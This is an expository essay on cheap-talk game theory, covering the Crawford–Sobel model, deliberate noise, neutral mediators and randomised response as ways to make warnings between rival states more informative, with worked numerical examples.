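# Neutral mediators and deliberate noise as aids to warnings between rival states

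## Why unverifiable warnings between rivals carry little information

In game theory, cheap talk means messages that require no sacrifice to send, bind no one and cannot be checked. Much of what governments tell each other about dangers is cheap talk. One state, the sender, learns of a hazard that could also harm a rival, such as a planned attack or a flaw in software that both countries run, and warns the rival. The rival, the receiver, must decide how strongly to respond, based on little more than the sender's word and what it knows of the sender's motives. Economists have studied this situation since the early 1980s. They have mainly found that such messages convey some information, but only in coarse form, and that they convey less the more the two sides' wishes differ.

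A warning can be true and specific and still look like a manoeuvre to the rival that receives it. In March 2024 American officials warned Russia of a terrorist attack two weeks before it happened, acting on an intelligence principle called the "duty to warn", Newsday (2024) reported. President Putin confirmed on 19 March that Russia had received the tip and dismissed it as "outright propaganda" and "blackmail", according to RFE/RL. Three days later an attack on the Crocus City Hall concert venue outside Moscow killed more than 140 people. American officials had given Iran a similar warning that January, before bombings in Kerman killed 95, but the Deccan Chronicle's account does not establish whether Iran took any extra precautions. Two cases cannot establish why a government ignores a warning, and Putin may have had domestic reasons for his choice of words.

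A state can doubt a rival's warning for two opposite reasons. The sender may exaggerate to provoke a stronger reaction than the facts justify, perhaps because that reaction would cost the receiver money or delay a weapons programme. Or it may conceal facts to get a weaker reaction, because a full account would expose a weakness the receiver could exploit.

A rival can sometimes suspect the same message of both exaggerating and understating a threat. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms, urged a faster move to newer encryption and said the public faced no immediate threat. An official in a rival capital could suspect that the urging was meant to make the country spend money needlessly, or that the reassurance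 was meant to keep it on vulnerable systems for longer. The official could not tell from the wording of the announcement which suspicion was right, if either was.

### The Crawford–Sobel model

The standard treatment comes from Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In its most common version the severity of the hazard, written θ, is a number between 0 and 1. The sender knows θ, while the receiver knows only that every value is equally likely. The sender sends one message, with no third party and no interference on the line (direct talk, for short), and the receiver then chooses a response *a*. The payoffs are:

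- receiver: −(*a* − θ)²
- sender: −(*a* − θ − *b*)²

The receiver wants a response that exactly matches the severity, θ, and the sender wants a response of θ + *b*. The bias, *b*, is the difference between the response the sender wants and the one the receiver would choose if it knew θ. Both sides know *b*, but only the sender knows θ.

A sender with a bias above 0 has a motive to exaggerate, and one with a bias below 0 has a motive to conceal. In the model, these cases are mirror images. If the scale is measured from its other end, with 1 − θ in place of θ and 1 − *a* in place of *a*, the receiver still wants *a* to match θ, and the sender's payoff is the same except that the sign of *b* is reversed. The analysis therefore only needs to cover the exaggerating sender, since flipping the scale gives the results for the concealing one. Silence needs no separate treatment either, because the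 receiver draws conclusions from it as it would from any other message.

The two states have a good deal of common interest, because both want a stronger response to a worse hazard. Without common interest, talk is useless. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, points out that every equilibrium is uninformative if one side's gain is always the other's loss, or if the sender wants the maximum reaction whatever the facts. Sobel (2007), in the lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, remarks that the need for common interest "naively" rules out communication with enemies. Enemies who face a shared hazard are a partial exception, and the model applies to them.

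An equilibrium is a set of strategies and beliefs in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. The receiver chooses the best response given what the message implies. With squared losses, that response is the average severity across all cases in which the sender would have sent the same message. The sender must satisfy a truth-telling condition, which means that it cannot gain by misreporting at any level of severity, given how the receiver will use the message.

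### Why full honesty collapses

Suppose the sender always reports θ exactly and the receiver believes it. Let *b* be 1/10 and the true severity θ be 0.5. An honest report brings a response of 0.5, but the sender wants 0.6. It can get that response by reporting 0.6, so it exaggerates the severity.

The receiver cannot correct for the known bias by subtracting 0.1 from every report, because a report of 0.6 would then bring a response of 0.5 again, and the sender would move up to 0.7. Any other fixed discount fails for the same reason. The problem arises with any code that lets the receiver work out the exact severity, since a sender at 0.5 does better by sending what a sender at 0.6 would have sent. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, a survey of theory and experiments, give this as the reason no fully revealing equilibrium exists for a sender with an upward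 bias.

The argument depends on the sender being able to exaggerate slightly. In an example from Wolitzky's lecture, severity can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. A sender with a bias of 3/16 and a true severity of 0 will claim 1/4, because that brings the response within 1/16 of what it wants, while the truth would leave it 3/16 away. With a bias below 1/8, the same lie would overshoot by more than the truth would fall short, so the sender tells the truth. Real hazards rarely come in such widely separated steps, but vague messages can create similar steps artificially. If a sender can credibly convey only "low" or "high", the smallest exaggeration available is large and provokes a larger response than even a biased sender wants.

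In equilibrium, a warning can convey only a range of severities. For any two responses that occur in the same equilibrium, there is some severity *t* at which the sender is indifferent between them, so the response it wants, *t* + *b*, lies halfway between the two. The sender prefers the lower response in all milder cases and the higher in all graver ones. The lower response is an average of severities no greater than *t*, so it is at least *b* below the response the sender wants, and the higher response must be equally far above it. Any two responses are therefore at least 2*b* apart, so only a limited number fit on the scale, and each corresponds to an unbroken range of severities. The original 1982 proof of the theorem on these equilibria contained errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected in a corrigendum, but the theorem stands.

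### How much gets through

The indifference condition determines the boundaries. Let the range just below a boundary *t* have length ℓ and the range just above it length ℓ′. The receiver answers each message with the midpoint of its range, so the two responses are *t* − ℓ/2 and *t* + ℓ′/2. The sender's preferred response, *t* + *b*, is halfway between them only if ℓ′ = ℓ + 4*b*, so each range is longer than the one below it by four times the bias *b*.

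With *b* = 1/10, the second range must be 0.4 longer than the first. The two lengths add up to 1, so they are 0.3 and 0.7. A third range is impossible because the second and third would have to be 0.4 and 0.8 longer than the first, and those differences alone add up to more than 1. The sender therefore conveys only whether severity lies in [0, 0.3) or in [0.3, 1], and the receiver responds with 0.15 or 0.65. When severity is 0.3, the sender wants a response of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from either one. When severity is 0.25, it wants 0.35, which is closer to the lower response, so it does best by reporting the lower range truthfully.

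The receiver's loss is the expected squared gap between its response and the true severity. Within a range of length ℓ, the squared gap averages ℓ²/12, and severity falls in that range with probability ℓ. The total loss across the two ranges, of lengths 0.3 and 0.7, is therefore (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12 = 37/1200, or about 0.031. A receiver with no message would always respond with 0.5, for a loss of 1/12, or 100/1200. Direct talk thus removes 63 percent of the loss.

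When a sender tends to exaggerate, "minor" is a fairly precise message, but an alarm covers everything from 0.3 to 1, so the receiver responds to a moderate problem and a catastrophe in the same way. For a sender that tends to conceal, with *b* = −1/10, the ranges become [0, 0.7) and [0.7, 1], and the receiver's responses are 0.35 and 0.85. An admission of serious danger is then informative, while a reassurance conveys almost no information.

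For *N* ranges the shortest has length 1/*N* − 2*b*(*N* − 1), which must be positive. Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, derive the general loss, which in the present terms is

receiver's loss = 1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3.

The first part is the loss with *N* equal ranges, and the second is the extra loss because the ranges have to be unequal. For a concealing sender, *b* is replaced by its absolute value. The table applies the formula to the largest number of ranges each bias allows. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) also gives the counts for the three smallest biases, and uses the model as a benchmark for the honesty of language models.

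| Bias | Most ranges possible | Receiver's loss | Share of the loss with no message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 4% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.0132 | 16% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.0263 | 32% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 37% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.0608 | 73% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.0833 | 100% |

A direct message can distinguish two ranges only if 1/2 − 2*b* is above zero, so when *b* is 1/4 or more, a single range covers the whole scale and the message conveys nothing. At a bias of 1/4, the two states still agree that a worse hazard calls for a stronger response, and they differ by only a quarter of the scale on how strong it should be.

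### Why both sides would prefer more information

On average, the sender does not benefit from the vagueness. Expanding the square in its payoff gives (*a* − θ)² − 2*b*(*a* − θ) + *b*². The middle term averages out to zero because the receiver's response to each message equals the average severity behind that message, which leaves the receiver's loss plus *b*². The sender cannot shift the response upward on average, since the receiver has already allowed for the sender's bias, and the sender suffers from the receiver's mistakes exactly as much as the receiver does.

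At *b* = 1/10 the sender's expected loss is 49/1200, against 12/1200 if it could be honest and believed. It would therefore bind itself to tell the truth if it could do so before learning the severity, but once it knows the severity, it is tempted to shade the report. It lacks commitment, the ability to keep to an announced rule when breaking it would look better at the time.

The losses in the table are a best case, because whenever two ranges are possible, there is also an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores every message and the sender, knowing this, puts no information into them. Sobel and Crawford argued that the two sides would settle on the finest set of ranges, since both prefer it in advance. Later theorists supported this with a test that an equilibrium passes if a sender facing the mildest possible hazard would not want to reveal that fact, even if it could. With *b* = 1/10,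 this sender wants a response of 0.1, and revealing itself would bring a response of 0. If all messages are ignored, it gets 0.5 and would rather reveal itself. With two ranges it gets 0.15, which is closer to what it wants than 0, so only the two-range equilibrium passes. This reasoning is sensible for an adviser and a client, but less reassuring for two governments that habitually disregard each other's statements. Jain and Roy concede that nothing in the model rules out the equilibrium in which the receiver ignores every message.

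The loss of 37/1200 is nevertheless the benchmark for other arrangements. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) proves that randomly altering messages by a known rule can produce a smaller loss. A neutral mediator can also do this.

### What the model leaves out

The sender and receiver in the model meet once, but real rivals deal with each other for decades, and if a state raises false alarms, others may not believe its next warning. *Noisy talk* describes a model by Olszewski in which a sender who cares enough about seeming honest reveals everything, provided the receiver has some information of its own and thinks the sender might be the kind that never lies. It is doubtful how much a concern for reputation helps with rare and novel hazards, because they leave little record to judge by.

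Lying also carries no penalty in the model, whereas an official caught in a lie may suffer for it at home or abroad. Sobel's notes show that as such penalties shrink towards zero, they rule out the equilibrium in which no one listens but leave the finest set of ranges in place. Larger penalties can sustain more precise reports.

The most important omission is evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes research on cheap talk from research on "verifiable disclosure", where a sender may withhold information but cannot lie. Sobel notes that if every sender can prove the hazard is at least as bad as it really is, even a sender who wants to exaggerate ends up revealing everything it knows. The sender with the gravest case proves it to avoid being taken for a milder one. Silence then implies a less grave case, so the sender with the next gravest case proves that, and so on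 down the scale.

But proving that a hazard exists often reveals other information too. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models an AI laboratory that has solid evidence of a dangerous capability and knows that publishing it will suggest to a competitor how far its research has advanced. The competitor believes the warning and may speed up because of it. Laboratories with the most valuable lead stand to lose the most by publishing, so they stay silent more often. In Ding's numerical example, 18 percent of advanced laboratories with a dangerous finding publish it, compared with 28 percent of less advanced ones. The cost of preparing a report deters many laboratories of both kinds, but the difference between the two figures comes entirely from the fear of helping a rival catch up.

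## How deliberate noise can make a warning more informative

A sender may lie or keep quiet because the receiver would learn too much from an honest message. If both sides know that messages sometimes go astray, the receiver learns less, and the sender may become willing to be honest. The game theorist Roger Myerson illustrated this in his 1991 textbook *Game Theory: Analysis of Conflict* with a messenger pigeon that gets lost half the time. If a pigeon arrives, the receiver knows that the sender released it, but if none arrives, the receiver can't tell whether the sender kept it at home or it got lost.

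Myerson (1994) returned to the example in *Communication, correlated equilibria and incentive compatibility*, and a blog post, *An Example Where Imperfect Message Transmission Helps* (2007), sets out the payoffs. The state of the world is A or B with equal probability, and the receiver chooses X, Y or Z. In state A the sender and receiver get (2, 3) from X, (0, 2) from Y and (−1, 0) from Z. In state B they get (1, 0) from X, (2, 2) from Y and (0, 3) from Z. With no message the receiver chooses Y, which gives the receiver an average payoff of 2, compared with 1.5 for X or Z.

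Suppose that pigeons always arrive and that the sender releases one only in state A. A missing pigeon then reveals state B, the receiver chooses Z, and the sender gets 0. The sender would do better to release the pigeon in state B too, because the receiver would choose X and the sender would get 1. But then the receiver would learn nothing from the pigeon's arrival. If half the pigeons get lost, a missing pigeon still leaves a one-in-three chance of state A, and the receiver can do no better than Y. In state B the sender now gets 2 by not releasing the pigeon and an average of 1.5 by releasing it, so it releases the pigeon only in state A. The receiver's average payoff rises from 2 to 2.25 and the sender's from 1 to 1.5.

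Noise here means randomly altering messages by a rule that both sides know, without the receiver being able to tell whether a given message was altered. In 1985, Françoise Forges published a game in which direct talk conveys nothing but a mediator helps both sides. *Incentive Constraints and Optimal Communication Systems* (Myerson, 1987) analysed an example by Joseph Farrell in which the two sides cannot communicate anything of substance without some noise.

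### A warning that only works with noise

In *Mediated Talk*, Blume, Lai and Lim (2019) designed a game with the same structure for a laboratory experiment. The payoffs below are theirs, but the story about two countries is only an illustration. The sender has discovered either a hazard that threatens both countries (state *s*) or an embarrassing failure of its own that the receiver could exploit (state *t*), and the two are equally likely. The receiver can join in a full response to the hazard (L), exploit the failure (C) or take general precautions (R). Each cell gives the sender's payoff and then the receiver's.

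| | L: joint response | C: exploit the failure | R: general precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s*: shared hazard | 110, 120 | 10, 0 | 60, 100 |
| *t*: embarrassing failure | 80, 0 | 10, 120 | 130, 90 |

A receiver that hears nothing takes general precautions, which are worth 95 to it on average, while either of the other responses is worth 60. The sender also averages 95.

Direct talk cannot improve on this. If the sender were honest, the receiver would join in a response after hearing "*s*" and exploit the failure after hearing "*t*". A sender with a failure would then get 10 for admitting it and 80 for claiming a shared hazard, so it would lie.

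Partial honesty also fails. The receiver never randomizes between L and C, because R is better whenever those two are equally good. Its possible answers can therefore be ranked from L through R to C, and a sender in state *s* always prefers the answer closest to L. If two messages led to different answers, every sender in state *s* would choose the one whose answer was closer to L. Only a sender in state *t* could then send the other message, but that sender would reveal its state and get 10, so no sender would use it.

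Now suppose the sender reports to a mediator that follows an announced rule. The mediator always passes on a report of "*t*", but it passes on a report of "*s*" only half the time and otherwise replaces it with "*t*".

If the sender reports honestly, a receiver that gets "*s*" knows there is a shared hazard and chooses the joint response. Half of all cases are real failures reported as "*t*", and another quarter are hazards whose reports the mediator changed to "*t*", so a receiver that gets "*t*" faces a two in three chance of a failure. Exploiting the supposed failure is worth 80 on average and general precautions are worth 93.3, so the receiver takes precautions.

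Honesty is then the sender's best policy in both states:

- In state *s*, reporting "*s*" brings 110 or 60 with equal probability, an average of 85. Reporting "*t*" brings 60.
- In state *t*, reporting "*t*" brings 130. Reporting "*s*" brings 80 or 130 with equal probability, an average of 105.

The sender averages 107.5 overall and the receiver 100, compared with 95 each without the mediator. The receiver gains because it sometimes learns for certain of a real hazard, and the sender gains because it sometimes gets the joint response it wants while its failures stay hidden among the altered reports. If the receiver always knew the truth, the sender would average only 60. A government with the sender's payoffs would refuse full disclosure even if it had to decide before learning which kind of secret it held, but it would accept this mediator.

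The more often the mediator passes on "*s*", the more both sides gain, up to a limit. If it does so with probability *p*, the sender averages 95 + 25*p* and the receiver 95 + 10*p*. But with a higher *p*, fewer altered reports are mixed in with the real failures. Given a message of "*t*", the chance of a real failure is 1/(2 − *p*). The receiver will exploit it when that chance exceeds 10/13, which happens when *p* exceeds 0.7.

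Above that rate the honest arrangement breaks down. Admitting failure brings the sender 10, so it reports a hazard whatever the truth. A half-honest equilibrium, in which the sender tells some lies and the receiver occasionally exploits the sender, remains possible up to a rate of 0.75, but the sender does worse in it than with no messages at all. At 0.7 the averages would be 112.5 and 102, the highest this kind of rule can produce. Blume and colleagues chose a rate of one half because a receiver at the limit is indifferent between two responses, and they wanted their subjects to have a clear reason to prefer one. The published version of the study, *Mediated talk* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2023), reports that mediation can help real subjects share information.

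### Why the sender cannot add the noise itself

A receiver would have no reason to believe a government that announced it would toss a coin before each warning about a shared hazard and, on tails, report a failure instead. If the coin landed tails, the sender would get 60 by following its rule and 110 by breaking it, and nobody else would see the coin. A receiver that understands this treats every "*t*" as a real admission and exploits it, so the arrangement unravels as it did under direct talk.

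A neutral mediator can commit the sender to a noisy channel because it gains nothing from the outcome and so has no reason to ignore the coin toss that adds the noise. In his MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, Wolitzky describes mediated communication as a case in which the sender commits to such a channel in advance but then chooses freely what to put into it. The sender can still lie to the mediator, so the rule for adding noise has to make lying unattractive. Applying the rule takes no judgement, so a carrier pigeon could replace the mediator if the sender cannot influence whether it arrives.

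The sender must also be limited to one attempt. If the pass-through rate is one half and the sender can file the same warning twice, with a separate coin toss for each, at least one "*s*" gets through three times in four, which is above the limit of 0.7. A receiver that knows about the second attempt will treat two "*t*"s as a likely failure and exploit it. In Myerson's example, even a slightly more reliable pigeon is too reliable, because the receiver is already indifferent between Y and Z when half the birds arrive.

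### Noise when severity is a matter of degree

With only two states and three responses, the mechanism is easy to see, but readers may suspect that it depends on the chosen payoffs. *Noisy talk*, by Blume and colleagues, adds errors to the Crawford–Sobel model, in which severity varies continuously. With probability ε, the receiver gets a message drawn at random from all possible messages, regardless of what the sender sent. Otherwise, the message arrives intact.

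In their main example, ε is 1/126 and the bias *b* is 1/10. With this bias, direct talk allows only two ranges and gives a loss of 37/1200. The errors make three ranges possible: [0, 0.04), [0.04, 0.32) and [0.32, 1].

The arrangement depends on how the two sides use their vocabulary. In one example, their code book has an enormous number of phrases. One phrase means that severity is in the middle range, and another means that it is in the top range. Every other phrase means that the problem is minor, and a sender with a minor problem picks one of these at random. An error replaces the sender's phrase with one drawn at random from the whole book, so the receiver almost always understands it as "minor".

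A receiver that gets either reserved phrase knows it is genuine and responds with the midpoint of that phrase's range, 0.18 or 0.66. Real minor problems are rare because their range is only 0.04 wide, so one "minor" message in six is an error. The average severity is 0.02 when a "minor" message is genuine and 0.5 when it is an error, so the receiver responds with (5/6) × 0.02 + (1/6) × 0.5 = 0.1.

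Without errors, the response to "minor" would be 0.02. A sender at the boundary of 0.04 wants 0.14, so it would exaggerate to get 0.18. The errors raise the response to "minor" to 0.1. The sender's ideal is then exactly halfway between the two responses, so it is indifferent between them. The same holds at the boundary of 0.32, where the sender wants 0.42 and the responses on either side are 0.18 and 0.66. No sender gains by misreporting.

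The receiver's loss falls to 36/1200. Blume and colleagues split the change into three effects.

| Situation | Receiver's loss |
|---|---|
| Direct talk with two ranges | 0.0308 |
| Three ranges and no errors (strategic effect) | 0.0280 |
| Errors occur, but the receiver can recognise them (direct effect) | 0.0285 |
| Errors occur and the receiver cannot recognise them (distortion effect) | 0.0300 |

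The strategic effect is the benefit of the sender's greater candour. This benefit could not occur on its own, because a sender on a perfect line would not keep to the three ranges. The direct effect is the harm from losing some messages. The distortion effect is the harm from hedging, since the receiver responds to every "minor" message as if it might be an error. Hedging cancels about half the benefit, but it also leads the sender to admit that a problem is minor.

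The improvement from 37 to 36 is small, but no mediator could do better at this bias. According to the formulas in *Noisy talk*, this arrangement beats direct talk at *b* = 1/10 only while the error probability is below about 2.5 percent. Blume and colleagues prove that a small enough amount of noise helps at almost every bias below 1/2, but the exceptions include 1/8 and 1/18. When the two sides want exactly the same thing, noise can only do harm, because without it they would share everything.

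The case for noise is much stronger when interests diverge further. Direct talk fails completely once the bias reaches 1/4, but Blume and colleagues show that for any bias from 1/4 up to 1/2, some information gets through at every error probability strictly between 0 and 1.

If *b* = 1/4 and the error probability is 1/6, with all errors reading as "minor", their equations give a boundary at 0.2. Half the "minor" messages are genuine, with an average severity of 0.1, and half are errors, with an average of 0.5, so the receiver responds with 0.3. It responds to an alarm with 0.6. A sender at the boundary wants a response of 0.45, halfway between the two. The receiver's loss is 76/1200, compared with 100/1200 with no information, even though one message in six is meaningless.

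The error probability need not be set precisely if the sender can choose among messages with different error rates. Blume and colleagues consider a channel whose reliability varies continuously from one message to another. If the ideal error rate falls within that range, there are equilibria in which senders put their more serious warnings into messages with almost exactly that rate, and the gain can be made arbitrarily close to the best possible. The two sides still have to coordinate on using the messages this way, and noise does not eliminate the equilibrium in which the receiver ignores every message.

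### Which errors the channel must produce

The direction of the errors matters as much as their frequency. With a bias *b* of 1/10 and errors in a tenth of all messages, the boundary between two ranges moves from 0.30 up to about 0.37 if every error reads as a reassurance. This makes the ranges more equal and the messages more informative. If every error reads as an alarm, the boundary moves down to about 0.28, and the receiver is worse off both because the ranges are less equal and because some messages are wrong. At a bias of 1/4 or more, the sender cannot convey anything in two ranges if the errors read as alarms.

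Noise therefore has to produce false copies of the message that the sender is reluctant to send. A sender that tends to exaggerate is reluctant to call a problem minor, because the receiver will then respond less strongly than the sender wants. For this sender, the noise should sometimes change a serious warning into a "minor" one. The receiver, knowing this, responds to every "minor" message a little more strongly, which gives the sender less reason to exaggerate.

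For a sender that tends to conceal, the errors must be false alarms. This follows from the symmetry of the model, although Blume and colleagues consider only a sender that exaggerates. Flipping the scale turns the lowest range into the highest. With *b* = −1/10 and ε = 1/126, the three ranges become [0, 0.68], (0.68, 0.96] and (0.96, 1], and the responses are 0.34, 0.82 and 0.9. One in six of the gravest alarms is now false, so the receiver answers such an alarm with 0.9 rather than 0.98. The sender therefore has slightly less reason to hide a catastrophe, and the receiver's loss is again 36/1200.

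The two-state game follows the same rule. The sender is reluctant to admit a failure, so the mediator has to produce false admissions. If it instead passed on every "*s*" and changed half the "*t*" reports to "*s*", the receiver would know that any "*t*" it received meant a failure and would exploit it. A sender with a failure would then average 70 by reporting it honestly and get 130 by lying.

Sometimes each message has to be wrong part of the time. *Mediated Talk* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2024), a short overview of the subject, describes a game with two equally likely states in which the sender gets nothing in either state if the receiver identifies it and responds accordingly. The mediator passes on the sender's report with probability 1/3 and otherwise sends one of the two messages at random, so each message is right two times in three. The receiver is then confident enough to lean towards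 one response but not to commit to it fully. The receiver's average payoff rises from 7 to 7.33 and the sender's from 2 to 4.33.

Alonso and Rantakari (2022) point to another way the placement of noise can matter. If the responses that tend to favour the sender are also less predictable, a sender that dislikes risk has a reason not to push for them. The effect in *Noisy talk* is different, and Blume and colleagues show that it can survive even when losses grow only in proportion to the size of the mistake.

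The formulas give equal weight to a false alarm and a false reassurance that miss the truth by the same distance, but two armed rivals may consider one worse than the other. A false report of a catastrophe could set off a mobilisation, and a lost alarm could leave a population unprotected. Whoever designs the channel also has to know whether the sender tends to exaggerate or conceal danger, because noise added on a guess may push the warnings in the wrong direction and make them worse.

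### Randomised response

Survey researchers also use deliberate noise. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner looked for a way to ask people about drug use, tax evasion and similar matters without exposing anyone who answered truthfully. In the version that Blume and colleagues describe, the respondent rolls a die in private. If the roll is 1 to 4, the respondent answers whether he or she has the stigmatising trait, and if it is 5 or 6, whether he or she lacks it. The interviewer hears "yes" or "no" but does not learn which question the respondent answered.

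Suppose that one person in ten has the trait and that everyone follows the instructions. A person with the trait answers "yes" with probability 2/3, and a person without it with probability 1/3. After a "yes", the chance that the respondent has the trait is

(0.1 × 2/3) / (0.1 × 2/3 + 0.9 × 1/3) = 2/11,

or about 18 percent. The answer raises the interviewer's suspicion from 10 to 18 percent, which is a long way from an admission. Across many respondents the noise averages out. If *y* is the share of "yes" answers, the share of people with the trait is 3*y* − 1, so 36.7 percent answering "yes" implies that 10 percent have it.

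With this protection, the survey in this example needs about 23 times as many respondents to match the precision of honest direct answers. That may be acceptable in a survey of thousands of taxpayers, but a question put to twenty governments would yield almost no information.

The respondent also controls the die, so someone who cares only about avoiding suspicion can ignore the roll and answer "no". Lars Ljungqvist, who formalised Warner's problem in 1993, assumed that people get some psychological reward from telling the truth. The die then works if it makes the harm respondents expect from an honest answer smaller than that reward. A respondent who gets no such reward is in the same position as a government tossing its own coin. Randomised response therefore suits individuals with ordinary scruples better than it suits rival states, unless someone else controls the die.

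### Vagueness, filtering and accidents

Economists sometimes use "noise" in a different sense from the one used here. Sobel and Crawford wrote that the sender in their model "introduces noise into his signal" by reporting only the range in which severity lies. The sender is being deliberately vague, but the message is true as far as it goes. When a government calls a hazard "serious" without giving details, the receiver doesn't have to wonder whether somebody changed the word on the way.

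A third party filters a report when it passes on less than it received, such as a coarser grade or a total without names, and alters nothing at random. In the Crawford–Sobel model, with one sender and one receiver, a fixed coarsening of the reports cannot improve on direct talk, because the sender could have sent the coarser message itself and would have the same incentives to misreport. Filtering can still protect a source or a technical detail, but the model does not include those benefits.

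Accidental errors are similar to deliberate noise. Blume and colleagues mention a speaker who picks the wrong words and a listener who mishears or misunderstands them, and their mathematics is the same whether or not anybody intended the errors. Both sides need only know how often errors occur and what they look like, but governments rarely know this about their own misunderstandings.

Accidents also tend to damage every kind of message, which can keep them from making warnings more informative. Suppose a faulty line in the hazard-and-failure game is as likely to change "*s*" to "*t*" as "*t*" to "*s*". For honest reports to help, the receiver must trust "*s*" enough to join in a full response, which requires an error rate of at most 2/11, or 18 percent. It must also doubt "*t*" enough not to exploit it, which requires an error rate of at least 3/13, or 23 percent. No error rate meets both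 conditions, so such a line does not help.

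## What a neutral mediator can add, and where it adds nothing

A faulty line damages every kind of message, but a mediator can choose which reports to alter and how often. It could also question the sender over several rounds, carry proposals back and forth, or give the receiver only hints. Game theorists have worked out the best result any of these procedures can achieve, and in the Crawford–Sobel model a short formula gives that result.

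### Honesty and obedience

A third party with no stake in the outcome first announces a mediation rule. The sender then learns the severity θ and privately reports a value to the mediator. The mediator applies the rule, which may call for a random draw, and recommends a response to the receiver. The receiver sees the recommendation but not the report, and can choose a different response.

Formally, the rule states the probability of each recommendation *a* after each possible report. Two conditions must hold for it to work:

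- Honesty: the truth-telling condition holds for the sender's reports to the mediator, provided the receiver follows the recommendations.
- Obedience: the receiver can do no better than to follow each recommendation, provided the sender is honest. With squared losses this means *a* = E[θ | *a*], so a recommendation must equal the average severity of the cases in which the mediator makes it.

Game theorists call the result a communication equilibrium. Myerson developed the concept in 1982, and Forges developed it in *An Approach to Communication Equilibrium* in 1986. The mediator in the hazard-and-failure game fits the definition if we read its messages as advice, where "*s*" means "make the joint response" and "*t*" means "take general precautions".

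The revelation principle shows that we lose nothing by studying only mediation with one private report and one recommendation. *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson's Nobel lecture (2007), gives the proof in a paragraph. The proof starts with any procedure, such as a week of talks through several go-betweens in which both sides bluff, and assumes that their strategies form an equilibrium. It then replaces the talks with a mediator who asks the sender for the truth. The mediator works out how the sender would have bluffed at the reported severity, how the talks would then have gone and what the receiver would have done at the end, and recommends that action to the receiver.

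If the sender could gain by lying to this mediator, it could also have gained in the original talks by behaving as if the severity were different. Those talks were in equilibrium, so it could not have gained that way. As Myerson puts it, in equilibrium "nobody can gain by lying to himself". The same reasoning applies to a receiver tempted to disobey.

Under the principle, any outcome that governments could reach by bluffing through a complicated procedure is also available through a simple one in which honesty is in their interest. So if honest mediation can't achieve an outcome, neither can any conversation or noisy channel. The principle doesn't imply that governments will be honest with mediators.

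### Why relaying and censoring add nothing

A mediator whose rule involves no chance can only relay or filter reports, and this cannot improve on direct talk. Because the sender can predict which recommendation each report will produce, it chooses a report just as it would choose a message to the receiver.

When only one side has private information, a mediator must leave something to chance to improve on direct talk. In *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) note an exception when both sides have private information, because a mediator who censors messages may then need both reports to decide what to withhold.

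### The lowest possible loss

Goltsman and colleagues were the first to solve for the best mediation rule in the Crawford–Sobel model. For any bias up to 1/2, the lowest loss the receiver can reach is

receiver's loss = *b*(1 − *b*)/3.

When the bias is 1/4, direct talk conveys nothing. Under their formulas, if the sender reports a severity below 1/6, the mediator recommends a response of 1/4. If the reported severity is 1/6 or more, the mediator recommends 7/12 nine times in ten and 1/4 the rest of the time.

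A receiver that gets the lower recommendation knows that the case has a two-thirds chance of being minor and a one-third chance of being graver. Minor cases have an average severity of 1/12 and graver ones 7/12, so the expected severity is 1/4 and the receiver obeys. A recommendation of 7/12 can only come from a graver case, and it equals the average severity of those cases.

The sender reports honestly because the boundary between the two reports is at a severity of 1/6. There it wants a response of 5/12, halfway between the two recommendations, so it doesn't care which one the receiver gets, or with what probability. In milder cases it prefers the report that always brings the lower recommendation, and in graver cases it prefers the one that usually brings the higher. The receiver's loss is 0.0625, compared with 0.0833 with no information.

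The rule for other biases has the same form. For the lowest range of reports, the mediator always recommends *b*. For each higher range, it usually recommends the midpoint, but with a fixed probability it recommends *b* instead. That probability is about one in sixteen at a bias of 0.2, one in ten at 0.25 and one in five at 0.4. This rule is equivalent to the noisy channel of Blume, Board and Kawamura, so a machine that garbles messages at the right rate does as well as the best human mediator. Other rules reach the same loss, and so does any random mixture of them.

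Under every rule that satisfies the obedience condition, the sender's expected loss is the receiver's plus *b*², as in direct talk. The two sides would therefore choose the same rule if they chose before the sender learned the severity. They may disagree once the sender knows it, and the sender may then reveal something about the severity by asking for a particular rule.

### Why no rule can do better

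The proof uses two ways of writing the sender's average loss. Let *L* be the receiver's loss and *ℓ*₀ the loss of a sender whose hazard has zero severity.

Obedience gives the first expression, *L* + *b*².

The second follows from honesty. A sender can always copy the report it would have made at a slightly different severity. If it does not want to, its payoff changes with severity only because the response it wants changes, and the rate of change depends only on the average response it gets. Adding up these changes from severity zero across the whole scale gives an average loss of *ℓ*₀ + *b* − 2*L*. This step also uses obedience and the assumption that all severities are equally likely.

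Since both expressions describe the same quantity,

*L* + *b*² = *ℓ*₀ + *b* − 2*L*, and so *L* = (*b*(1 − *b*) + *ℓ*₀)/3.

A loss cannot be negative, so *L* is smallest when *ℓ*₀ is zero. A mediation rule is therefore the best possible if and only if the sender with the mildest hazard gets *b*, exactly the response it wants.

The equation also gives the loss from direct talk. At *b* = 1/10, the mildest sender gets a response of 0.15 when it wants 0.10, so *ℓ*₀ is 0.0025 and *L* is 0.0925/3, or 37/1200. The noisy channel with three ranges lowers that response to exactly 0.10, so no mediator can improve on that channel at this bias.

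The exact formula depends on this model's assumptions of squared losses, constant bias and a uniform distribution. Goltsman and colleagues report that they could extend the main argument to a somewhat larger family of distributions. Real hazards are mostly minor and occasionally catastrophic, so the general pattern of the result is a better guide to them than the numbers.

### What binding arbitration would achieve

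Like a mediator, an arbitrator hears from the sender, but the receiver has to carry out the arbitrator's decision. The obedience condition no longer applies, so the best rule is quite different from a mediator's. The arbitrator gives the sender whatever response it wants, up to a ceiling of 1 − *b*.

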